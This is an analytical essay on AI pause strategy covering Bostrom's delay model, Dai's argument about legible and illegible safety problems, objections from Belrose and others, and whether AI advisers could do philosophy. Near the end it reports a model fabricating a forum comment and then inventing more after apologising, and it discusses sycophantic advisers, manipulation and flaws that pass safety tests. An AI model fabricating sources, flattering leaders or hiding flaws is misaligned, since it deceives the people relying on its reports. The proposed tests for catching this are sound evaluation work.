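Bostrom has defended both very long delays and very short ones, depending on whose interests he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted the interests of everyone who might ever live. If humanity can settle other galaxies, each year of delay wastes resources that could have supported an enormous number of people. But those resources will last for billions of years, so the waste is a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

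*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He therefore compares building it to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette.

He first considers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without it, and that a successful launch would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. The result depends heavily on the assumption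 about ageing. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if they launch today, and let *r* be the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1 in 40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, 1 in 1,400. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

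(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this comes out negative, they should launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk of catastrophe today | Safety work cuts it by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
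| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Risk at which to stop waiting | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1% |

Delays are short when safety work is very fast, because it soon finishes, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. In the last row, where safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, people should launch while there is still a 19 per cent chance that everyone will die, because another year's work would remove only about two percentage points of risk, and about 2.5 per cent of people would die in the meantime.

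Bostrom then considers how other factors change the best delay. When the risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, they should launch immediately. He finds that aversion to gambling with one's life lengthens the delay somewhat, while giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor shortens it.

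A medical breakthrough could change the answer much more. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. A society that paused AI could spend more on looking for one.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom denies that the analysis supports any particular policy. The paper counts only existing people, and he said in the LessWrong discussion of it that he would not argue that this is the correct approach, or the one he would endorse overall. He wrote in his introduction to the paper that he had planned to include future people as well, but left them out because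 the paper was already long.

Counting future people can make a great difference to how long a pause should last. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the other existential risks that continue while people wait. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch, proportionally, by more than the yearly risk from everything else. If that other risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from AGI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait about 29 years, until the risk from AGI is below 1 per cent. If only existing people count, the same figures give a delay of 8 months. Binder was still surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few per cent, and he adds that selfish actors should accept even larger ones.

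Both calculations require people to know how fast the risk is falling, which they don't know when a danger is hard to perceive. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and they believe that safety work halves it every year, but it really falls by 1 per cent a year. Under Bostrom's formula, they would wait just under four years and launch believing the risk was 3.4 per cent, when it was actually 48 per cent.

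Bostrom adds safety tests to try to deal with such uncertainty. In this version, researchers start with seven equally likely values for the risk, between 1 and 99 per cent, which average 50 per cent. They test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The average risk is 40 per cent by the first test, and a pass lowers it to about 24 per cent. The best plan is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

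That is sensible for dangers the tests can detect. But a system with a hidden flaw may pass as often as a safe one, in which case a pass should leave the estimate at 40 per cent. Similarly, the uploads' cheerful reports should leave a regulator's doubts about their consciousness unchanged.

### Does a long pause achieve much more than a short one?

MacAskill supports slowing AI down, but thinks fairly short delays would provide much of the benefit. He considers a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, and argues that the value of extending it grows at most logarithmically, so each doubling of its length adds no more than the one before. Extending it from 6 months to 1 year would therefore add at least as much value as extending it from 10 years to 20, and would be far easier.

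His reasons are that research usually has diminishing returns and that nobody can gain more from a problem once it is fully solved. He also argues that even a short delay would give leaders time to notice what was happening and help society start moving towards the viatopia he proposes.

Dai thinks some problems may need a pause of several decades. People may have to understand consciousness before they can treat AI systems well, and solve metaphilosophy before they can defend themselves against AI-powered persuasion. He also suspects that advanced AI naturally favours concentrated power, a problem that may have no good solution. He says his case for a long pause doesn't strictly depend on the shape of MacAskill's curve, but he gives three reasons why longer pauses might bring rising returns.

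The first is that a near-best future may require people to solve many problems, and failing at any one could lose most of the value. To illustrate, Dai gives the function

f(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10)

If *x* is the length of the pause in years, f can stand for the chance of solving one problem. It starts at one half, and each decade halves the chance of failure. If there are four such problems and the chance of solving each is independent of the others, the chance of solving them all is f multiplied by itself four times:

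| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Gain from the last 10 years | Chance of solving all four | Gain from the last 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | | 0.06 | |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 20 years | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 30 years | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.19 |

With one problem, each decade adds half as much as the one before. With four, each additional year adds more than the last until the pause has lasted ten years, and less from then on. For N equal and independent problems, this turning point comes after

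10(log₂N − 1) years

which is 30 years for 16 problems and about 56 years for 100. At the turning point, the chance of failing at any given problem has fallen to 1 in N. The chance of solving all of them is then at most about 37 per cent, however many there are. Dai's argument therefore gives a reason not to give up on a long pause when its first years seem to achieve little, but it doesn't imply that returns keep rising.

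The example also refutes one of MacAskill's reasons. A limit on the total gain means returns must eventually fall, but they can rise at first, as they do with the four problems.

Both men's conclusions depend on how hard the problems are. Even with a single problem, extending a pause from 6 months to 1 year gains less than 0.02 under Dai's function, while extending it from 10 years to 20 gains 0.125. This is because he chose a problem on which a decade's work only halves the chance of failure. If six months' work halved it, the shorter extension would gain 0.125 and the longer one almost nothing.

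When people must solve several problems, uncertainty about how hard they are supports MacAskill's logarithmic rule only if the problems tend to be easy or hard together. A logarithm is a natural way to allow for uncertainty about a single problem. Suppose a problem could take anything from about five weeks to a century, and every doubling of the time is equally likely to bring the solution. Extending a pause from 6 months to 1 year then adds 0.10 to the chance of solving it, as does extending it from 10 years to 20. But if people must solve four such problems, and their difficulties are independent, the first extension adds about 0.01 to the chance of solving them all, while the second adds 0.15.

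The four problems might well be linked. Dai thinks that understanding philosophical reasoning would help with many other questions, so one breakthrough could solve several problems at once. If solving one meant solving all four, the chance of solving them all would be the same as the chance of solving one, and the rising returns would disappear. The problems may also differ in difficulty. If one is much harder than the rest, the value of a longer pause depends almost entirely on that one.

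People also may not need to solve them all. If the value of the future depended on the average of the four results, returns would again not rise. But MacAskill can't easily make this objection, because he and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future behaves more like their product.

Dai's second reason is that people might use a long pause to enhance human intelligence. Each generation of more intelligent researchers could speed up the work. Because children take about 20 years to grow up, a 15-year pause would gain little from this, while a 40-year pause might gain a great deal. But the enhancement would itself be a powerful new technology and could carry hidden dangers.

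His third reason is that humanity might reach a threshold of understanding beyond which it makes nearly the best possible decisions about AI, including whether to continue the pause. The last bit of progress before that threshold would be extremely valuable. But the threshold is hard to plan around, because nobody knows where it is, and people might believe they had reached it when they hadn't.

Some people doubt that even decades would be enough. One commenter points out that people have spent centuries on some of these problems, such as how to ensure that someone acting for others serves their interests. Another thinks no government could sustain a pause long enough to matter.

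The second doubt supports MacAskill's preference for easier goals, but the choice depends on how much easier they are. On Dai's four-problem curve, extending a pause from 10 years to 20 gains about 28 times as much as extending it from 6 months to 1 year. The shorter extension would therefore be the better goal only if campaigners were more than about 28 times as likely to achieve it. That could be true, since governments that agree to a six-month pause may easily accept another six months, and hardly any governments have stopped a valuable technology for 20 years.

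### Pause now, or wait until AI can help?

Tom Davidson, a colleague of MacAskill's at Forethought, thinks a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI is capable enough to help solve the problems. He thinks opportunities to pause are limited and should be saved for when they would help most. A developer can pause for only so long before less responsible rivals catch up, and the public may tolerate only so much delay. He thinks a pause just after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

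Bostrom also favours a late pause, advice he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Once a system exists, safety researchers can study it, run it in a restricted environment and use its abilities in their research, instead of guessing how it will work. He expects safety research to progress very rapidly for weeks or months and fast for about another year, with diminishing returns after that. In most of the cases he considers, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years. It can even be worth speeding up earlier development to reach this stage sooner.

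Dai questions whether there can be only one pause. Stopping now would create inspection systems and a precedent that would make it easier to stop again. Researchers could also use the time to make the next AI systems better at philosophy and strategy, and so more useful during a later pause. He would like people to work on metaphilosophy and to persuade companies to consider building AIs that are uncertain about morality and want to do what is right. He thinks some chances to improve the future will be gone if nobody does this before such systems arrive.

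Davidson accepts that a pause now might make a later one more likely, but fears it would make one less likely if people see nothing useful come of it. Davidson also estimates that a year's pause later would do ten times as much good as a year's pause now. On that estimate, pausing now is still worthwhile unless it reduces the chance of the later pause by more than 10 percentage points. If it increases that chance, the case for pausing now is strong.

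That estimate also assumes that AI can help with the problems that matter. Dai doubts that AI will be good at philosophy, and how much it helps could vary by danger. Capable AI might greatly speed up a search for software flaws. But if it produced only persuasive but mistaken arguments about consciousness, a late pause would be no better than an early one, and might be worse.

The case for waiting also depends on people recognising the right moment and still being able to stop. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to doubt this. By then, companies will have invested more, workers and governments will depend on the systems, and the AI may have begun to influence people's judgement. With a danger such as mirror bacteria, researchers must stop before anyone makes the organism they would like to study, because the organism is itself the danger.

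Davidson suggests slowing down as an alternative to stopping completely. If people can delay AI by a total of two years, they could spread the delay over several generations and solve problems as they appear. During a complete stop, they would have only the same systems to study. This is a good reason to prefer a slowdown when each generation reveals the problems of the next, but a slowdown doesn't help with a flaw that first appears in the final system.

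### How a pause could go wrong

In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI, which Scott Alexander describes in *Pause For Thought*. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible, and whether it would help. They partly agreed on what a successful pause would require. Governments would ban the most advanced models, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, and allow smaller ones, perhaps under a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration.

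In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose argues that a pause would make disaster more likely. Her first concern is that it would make safety research worse. Researchers learn by trying ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would leave them with models they could already control fairly well. She points out that the field had no general AI system to study before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and she thinks its theoretical work achieved little and spread misleading ideas.

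A critic replied that the failure of the earlier work doesn't show that the newer work will succeed. Present methods may teach a model to behave well without changing its goals. Belrose's point about weak models is also somewhat weaker now, because a pause today would leave researchers with far more capable systems to study than they had in 2023. But her argument still applies to problems that only a stronger system would reveal.

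Her second concern is that AI might advance too suddenly after a pause for anyone to correct its mistakes. If governments stop the training of new models but let computer hardware keep improving, developers will have much more computing power when they resume. Belrose notes that the performance of AI chips for a given price doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, developers could buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money after 10 years, and 256 times as much after 20.

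This objection is much stronger against long pauses than short ones, since a one-year pause would give developers only about a third more computing power. Governments could reduce the problem by also controlling chips, or by gradually raising the permitted size of models. Belrose doubts they would manage either, because chips have many ordinary uses and she expects a pause to end hastily or haphazardly.

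Her third concern is that work would move elsewhere. She doesn't expect every important country to sign a treaty, because each could gain so much by staying out or cheating. She thinks careless researchers would move to countries without a ban, or rent computers there while working secretly at home. Other participants answered that governments have agreed to give up valuable technologies before, including CFCs. The comparison is imperfect because manufacturers could switch from CFCs to other chemicals, while advanced AI has no obvious substitute.

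Belrose would oppose even a pause that every country joined. She thinks it would need a world authority so powerful that it could become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. In the discussion, she put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 per cent if a global pause were successfully enforced, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI at only 1 or 2 per cent.

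Another participant objected that Belrose had not said what sort of enforcement she meant. A world body with its own army is much more dangerous than an ordinary treaty with inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has mostly worked, and it has not produced a world government. Belrose answered that an ordinary treaty might be enough, but she thought global government would very probably be necessary. If inspections carried a 1 per cent risk of tyranny and AI a 10 per cent risk of extinction, the pause would be the better choice. There is little evidence for either pair of figures.

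A pause may also become harder to enforce the longer it lasts. As long as training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive chips, inspectors can watch a limited number of large data centres. If chips improved as fast as Belrose expects, a project that needs 10,000 of them today would need about 40 after 20 years. Inspectors could find 40 chips only by searching ordinary offices and homes. A pause of decades would therefore need either strict control of chip-making from the start or steadily more intrusive policing.

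Matthew Barnett worries that a pause might never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he distinguishes technology moratoriums that are soon lifted, such as the one on recombinant DNA research, from those that governments later turn into indefinite bans. He thinks an indefinite ban on AI would probably do more harm than good, and that campaigning for a pause without specifying its length makes such a ban more likely. He is uncertain about a brief pause.

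Bostrom explains how a temporary pause could become permanent even if nobody intended it. When the launch date arrives, people may decide to wait a little longer, and do the same at the next date. This could happen even if everyone's preferences were consistent. If those in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they have good personal reasons to wait, and by the time their deadline comes, others like them have taken over.

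He thinks a pause by one developer with a lead over its rivals is less likely to become permanent, because it ends when they catch up. But such leads now last only a few months. A government can stop work for longer, but exempting national security may push AI development into the military. A worldwide ban is the hardest to escape and the most likely to become permanent, because the work couldn't continue anywhere else.

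But an indefinite ban need not last forever. If governments had a 3 per cent chance of lifting it each year, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. On Bostrom's count of existing lives, a 50-year ban would be a terrible loss, but humanity as a whole could recover from it. It would become an existential catastrophe only if something, such as a permanent tyranny, prevented later generations from lifting it.

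Hidden dangers are especially likely to lead to the kind of pause Barnett fears, because tests may never show that it is safe to resume. One remedy is a sunset clause like the one Williams recommends, but that would make it hard to sustain a pause for as long as Dai thinks necessary. If governments had to renew a pause every two years, and each vote had an 80 per cent chance of passing, the pause would have about a 4 per cent chance of lasting 30 years.

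## Make hidden problems clear, and test whether AI can help

A pause that governments must keep renewing will end early if the people voting on it can't see why it is needed, so somebody has to explain the hidden danger to them. Dai thinks explaining such dangers does more good than most direct work on AI safety, and that some of that work does harm.

### When solving a problem does harm

His argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* has four steps:

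1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a problem they understand looks unsolved.
2. Researchers who solve such a problem therefore bring deployment forward.
3. Leaders don't wait for problems they can't see, so an earlier deployment leaves less time to solve those.
4. Solving legible problems may therefore do little to prevent an existential catastrophe, or even make one more likely.

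Work on an illegible problem doesn't bring deployment forward, but developers may never use the solution if they don't see the need for it. Explaining the problem gives leaders a reason to wait. Dai therefore considers making a problem highly legible almost as good as solving it.

In an invented example, a company's leaders know that their new AI system would help terrorists make biological weapons, and they will release it once researchers have fixed this problem. They don't know that it would also slowly corrupt its users' values. At the present pace, researchers will solve the weapons problem in year 10 and the values problem in year 8. A new team could solve the weapons problem by year 6.

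| Do leaders see the values problem? | Does the new team help? | Weapons problem solved | Values problem solved | Release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Year 10 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Safe |
| No | Yes | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 6 | Two years too early |
| Yes | No | Year 10 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 8 | Safe, and two years sooner |

The team does the same work in the second and fourth rows, but it causes a disaster in the second and brings the benefits sooner in the fourth. If there were also a third problem that leaders couldn't see and researchers wouldn't solve until year 9, the release in the fourth row would come too early as well. Dai concludes that researchers who make a problem legible should then consider moving on, because solving it can do harm if other problems are still hidden.

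The harm in the second row occurs only if the values problem is solved between the two release dates, year 6 and year 10. If researchers needed until year 50, the system would be dangerous in either year, and the team would have made nothing worse. If instead the solution is equally likely to come at any time in the next 40 years, moving the release from year 10 to year 6 raises the chance of releasing the system before the values problem is solved from 75 to 85 per cent.

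The harm also depends on leaders waiting for the weapons fix. If they would have released the system in year 6 anyway, the team removes one danger without adding another. If each unsolved problem carries the same small risk of catastrophe, the team does more harm than good only if leaders are more than about 91 per cent likely to wait. With these figures, Dai's conclusion applies only to problems that would almost certainly delay a release.

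### Is it still worth solving the visible problems?

Dai anticipates a reply from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. As Dai restates it, solving some hard problems requires first solving easier and more legible ones. Researchers who learn to align present models gain knowledge and skills they will need for systems too advanced for people to check. In the timeline, the team would do no harm if its work on weapons also brought the values solution forward by two years.

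Dai questions how much the harder problems depend on the easier ones and how promising current approaches are. He would also ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on. A commenter on Dai's post is more pessimistic and thinks that people often solve legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones worse, with training on ratings as the main example.

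Dai argues against doing something plainly good on the grounds that others will respond badly, and the same commenter is suspicious of arguments of that form. The usual answer to them is that good things are good, and a more careful one is that people should fix the bad response instead of having less of the good thing. The commenter doesn't fully endorse either. Dai replies that people who make AI more capable could defend their work the same way, since everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and capable, and they could trust others to handle the safety.

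Dai has the stronger argument, at least for problems that hold up a release. A company pays for the weapons fix so that it can release the product. The team should therefore expect its work to lead to an early release, and can't treat that release as someone else's unforeseeable mistake.

Most of the other objections are that the model is too simple. Dai says he thought of the argument while wondering why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining the AI company Anthropic, even though Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety. A commenter replies that Carlsmith's work won't speed anything up. Carlsmith would help write the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave, and no company is likely to delay a system because that document is mediocre. The commenter concludes that without him, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and behave worse.

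Dai answers objections like this by replacing "legible problems" with "problems that are actually likely to hold up deployment". The argument then holds, but for far fewer problems. His examples are an AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons on demand and one that openly wants to cause human extinction. These are also among the problems people would least like to leave unsolved. After reading the post, one reader reported caring slightly less about preventing AI from assisting with such weapons, which is harmful if leaders don't wait for a solution before deploying.

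Commenters also point out that a catastrophe could begin during training or testing, before deployment. And a problem often becomes easier to solve as it becomes easier to see, because researchers can then demonstrate it in a small system and test remedies. In such cases, researchers who dropped the problem once it was clear would be stopping just as their work became productive.

Another commenter thinks Dai and the researchers he criticises mainly disagree about which problems will become obvious on their own. Many researchers expect AI's faults to become obvious as it grows more capable, as some have since the release of ChatGPT. If so, they should work on problems that companies ignore today but will recognise just before deployment, so that solutions are ready in time. The commenter finds this strategy in a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. It is sensible for faults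 in a model's behaviour but won't work for a mistake like the one about uploading, which would never become obvious.

### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety work could do harm even if everybody understood every problem. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall. Refusing seems kinder, because a fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a higher fall could kill her.

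The argument about AI has four premises. A safety failure is certain at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse. It follows that we shouldn't make AI safer.

Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle, and ask people who reject the conclusion to say which premise is false. The first is the obvious candidate. Suppose a failure now would kill 10,000 people, and safety measures would postpone it until it would kill a million. If failure is certain either way, the measures lead to 990,000 more deaths. But if they had a more than 99 per cent chance of preventing failure permanently, they would save lives on average.

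Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety could become that reliable:

- **Bottlenecks.** People have to write the rules and the code, and people make mistakes.
- **The difficulty of perfection.** Each further improvement takes finer control, as when a darts player aims at a smaller and smaller target, while an AI can do damage without aiming at all.
- **Fluctuations.** People might use powerful AI to strengthen their defences as fast as its capacity for harm grows. But the defences need to fall behind only briefly, and the later this happens, the worse it will be.

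These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't guarantee one. In reply to a different objection, Cappelen and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure of an AI catastrophe, because a superintelligence might ignore us, as we mostly ignore ants.

The second weakness is that the argument compares only first failures. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier, but it still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree that we should save the village, but reply that AI may be different, because a disaster in the village might lead the town to protect itself. They add that AI that seems safe would attract money and so become dangerous sooner, which is close to Dai's reasoning.

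The argument is most relevant to dangers that cause small failures before large ones. If safety measures hide the small failures, people lose the evidence that would have made them stop. With a danger that has no small version, such as a mirror bacterium, any fall would be fatal to the climber, so an early fall has no benefit. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this, noting in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal.

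Even someone who accepts every premise would do better to talk the climber down than to refuse the chalk. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and limits on hardware as possible implications. A company that could have stopped work could hardly defend letting its product kill 10,000 people as a warning. Dai's argument also favours stopping, but he thinks the delay would be useful because people may solve the hidden problems if they have enough time.

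### Telling leaders that they are missing something

Before explaining a hidden problem, it helps to know why it is hidden. A commenter on Dai's post suggests four reasons, and each seems to call for a different kind of explanation:

| Why leaders don't see the problem | What might help |
|---|---|
| It affects only future systems | A demonstration in a small system built to have the flaw |
| It takes many steps to understand | Teaching, with a thought experiment such as the uploading example |
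| It conflicts with a false assumption about present systems | A clear counterexample |
| It is emotionally or politically inconvenient | Outside pressure, since leaders may prefer not to understand |

Dai has little hope of explaining everything this way. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* has 25 entries, from the foundations of probability to the difficulty of winning a race while being careful. He writes that even the greatest plausible effort might not be enough to explain them all. He also thinks his main weakness has been that few people outside LessWrong read him.

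He therefore suggests giving leaders the general warning that they are probably missing something important. This has an advantage over explaining one danger at a time. Dai criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, for focusing too much on the danger of a misaligned AI taking over. If somebody solved alignment, the public would see no further reason to hold back, although many other problems would remain.

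Dai cites his own argument as part of his evidence that people miss important considerations. The argument is short, and people had seriously discussed existential risk from AI for two or three decades, yet he knew of nobody who had written it down. Some readers reply that it was already implicit in what many researchers were doing, and one had a "duh" reaction. Another reader supports Dai, arguing that there are far more possible lines of thought than people to follow them, so experts may complete long and difficult proofs while nobody happens to try an easy step in another direction.

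A leader might accept all this and still ask how many problems remain unseen. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and a similar method could give a rough answer here. Suppose two teams search the same AI system separately for problems. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's problems, so if it found the same share of all problems, the total is

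20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the teams have found 30, so they have missed about 30 more. If the teams tend to miss the same kinds of problems, the true number is higher. Two teams of engineers might both overlook a philosophical mistake, for example, so the teams should have different training. The method also doesn't measure how serious the missing problems are.

One commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* thinks companies won't understand a problem when it is unprofitable to do so, and would pressure them from outside instead. The commenter proposes discouraging people from working at AI companies, supporting protests and lawsuits, and spreading control of AI more widely. Dai sees some sense in discouraging people from joining, except those who would work on illegible problems or explain them to colleagues. But he opposes spreading control, because many small developers would still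 have to compete, and he doubts that the average person cares more about metaethics than the head of an AI company does. He would prefer international agreements and regulation that override the market.

### Could an AI adviser help with philosophy?

Dai sees some hope in explaining the problems on his list to future AI advisers, who could then advise the leaders. Since many of the problems are philosophical, this would work only if the advisers were good at philosophy.

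In their 2019 exchange, Shah suggested that people working with a controllable AI could attempt anything they might have attempted alone, including metaphilosophy. Dai answered that if people have made little progress on metaphilosophy by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't help much with it. Shah was unconvinced. He argued that if the subject is too hard, there is little point in working on it now either, and if people just haven't tried, he saw no reason why an AI couldn't start where they left off.

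They disagreed more deeply about whether AI would widen the gap between technology and philosophy. Shah suspected that AI might even narrow the gap. He reasoned that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so there may be a lot of room for improvement, and that AI can learn from the large amount of philosophy on the internet. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong. Dai replied that science and engineering probably have at least ten times as many papers as philosophy, and that they also have experiments. He also expected developers to spend more on technical ability because customers want it. Shah answered that people already spend more on technology than on philosophy, so this would only continue the current imbalance.

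An AI could greatly help philosophers and still leave philosophy further behind technology. Suppose it makes technology advance ten times as fast as today and philosophy three times as fast. After five years, people would have 50 years' worth of new technology and only 15 years' worth of philosophy to guide its use. If they paused new technology during those five years but kept using the AI for philosophy, they would still gain the 15 years' worth of philosophy. So an AI that is relatively weak at philosophy could be inadequate without a pause but valuable during one, as long as its help is real.

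In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, written in a personal capacity, Carlsmith is less worried than Dai about AI's ability to do good philosophy, which he says sufficiently advanced AI will probably have by default. He is more concerned about whether AI will be disposed to do it. For example, a superintelligence might be able to predict exactly how people would extend their idea of honesty to a new situation, but not be disposed to apply it that way itself.

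He also thinks people can leave most philosophical questions for later. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. People can survive most philosophical mistakes if they can still correct them. He would first build AIs that follow instructions and don't turn against people, then use them to work on the harder questions.

His main exception is manipulation. It isn't always clear where honest persuasion ends and manipulation begins, especially when a superintelligence acts in ways people can't follow. People can't leave this question for AI advisers to settle later, because the advisers could already be manipulating them by then. Carlsmith and Dai both think that at least one difficult philosophical problem may have to be solved before people can safely rely on AI to solve the others.

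### The case for handing the questions to AI

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, goes further than Shah or Carlsmith. He thinks people should probably hand important decisions to AI because it may be better at philosophy than they are. He gives about 60 per cent odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AIs would probably come closer to those answers than humans even if they fell short.

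His best argument is an analogy with people. We know many things that no experiment can verify, such as that the universe did not spring into existence five minutes ago already looking old. Our philosophical ability came as a by-product of evolution selecting our ancestors for reproduction. AI developers would aim at that ability more directly, so they might do better.

One objection is that an AI may need to feel pleasure and pain to understand why they matter. He answers that AI could pick up the relevant intuitions from human writing, and that if this isn't enough, people should build conscious AIs for the purpose. But Metzinger wants to ban the creation of such minds until people can tell whether they suffer.

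He describes two plans for getting reliable answers. In one, which he calls the escalating ladder, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to train a model that is slightly better than the philosophers. That model grades the next one, and so on. The plan relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce.

Small errors could build up from one model to the next. If each model had a 95 per cent chance of passing on a sound standard, the standard would have only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations, and people might not notice if it failed. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. The two also discussed the danger that people would reject moral conclusions that seemed weird, and so lock in something mediocre.

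The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories. Developers would see which AIs did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and then ask those AIs the questions whose answers nobody can check.

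Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan, but admits that good reasoning about ethics may differ from good reasoning about science, or may depend on starting with the right intuitions. This matters in the uploading example, where two AIs could be equally good at predicting everything an upload would say and do, yet disagree about whether it was conscious. A contest over checkable questions might not distinguish between them.

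He suggests trusting AIs when different methods lead to the same answer. If five advisers were each 70 per cent likely to be right, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if all five had learned the same mistake from the same human books, their shared answer would still be only 70 per cent likely to be right.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) gives a reason to expect philosophy to differ less from other subjects. The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science, though not a natural one, much like mathematics or computer science. If he is right, methods that work for AI in those fields might also work in philosophy. Dai could answer that mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but philosophers have no agreed way to check an argument about consciousness.

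### How to test an adviser

The evidence in this debate about how well existing models do philosophy is mostly informal. Bentham's Bulldog's impression is that they are better at it than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. A blind comparison, in which philosophers graded essays without knowing who wrote them, would be better evidence, though it could still reward essays that merely sound competent. In the discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai warns that it is much easier to make an AI seem better at philosophy than to make it better, and that the appearance of improvement would give people false security.

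Someone asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model released in 2025, to read Dai's post on this subject and the discussion below it. The model described a comment by Christiano that did not exist. When corrected, it apologised, promised to use only the actual discussion, and invented more. This is one anecdote, and developers have since built better models, so it is weak evidence about current systems. But readers caught the error only because they could check the summary against the comments, and they would have no such record for checking an argument about what is valuable.

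Tests could tell a government more about three things it needs from an adviser.

**Finding flaws.** Testers could give the AI old safety cases that turned out to contain mistakes, such as the Castle Bravo prediction or the first collider review. The AI would need to have no prior knowledge of the mistakes, or it might just remember them. Testers should count false alarms as well as successes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 safety cases contain a serious flaw, and the AI finds 10 of them but also objects to 5 per cent of the sound cases. Only about 1 in 6 of its warnings would be right, but it could still be very useful because experts would have to check 59 warnings instead of 1,000 cases.

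**Resisting flattery.** A sycophantic AI model tells users what they want to hear. Testers could submit the same safety argument twice, once from a leader who favours release and once from a leader who opposes it. If the model's verdict changes to match each leader's opinion, the model will make hidden problems harder to see, because each leader will believe that an independent adviser agrees.

**Persuading people only of what is true.** Testers could have the AI argue for true and false answers to questions that its audience can't answer but the testers can. If it convinced people of 80 per cent of the true answers and 70 per cent of the false ones, its success in convincing someone would be almost no evidence that an answer was true. Someone who initially thought an answer had a 50 per cent chance of being true should raise that to only 53 per cent after being convinced.

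All three tests use questions with known answers, so a good score doesn't show that the AI is reliable on questions without them. A bad score is more informative, because an AI that flatters leaders or misleads people about physics is unlikely to be more trustworthy about consciousness, where nobody can check its answers.

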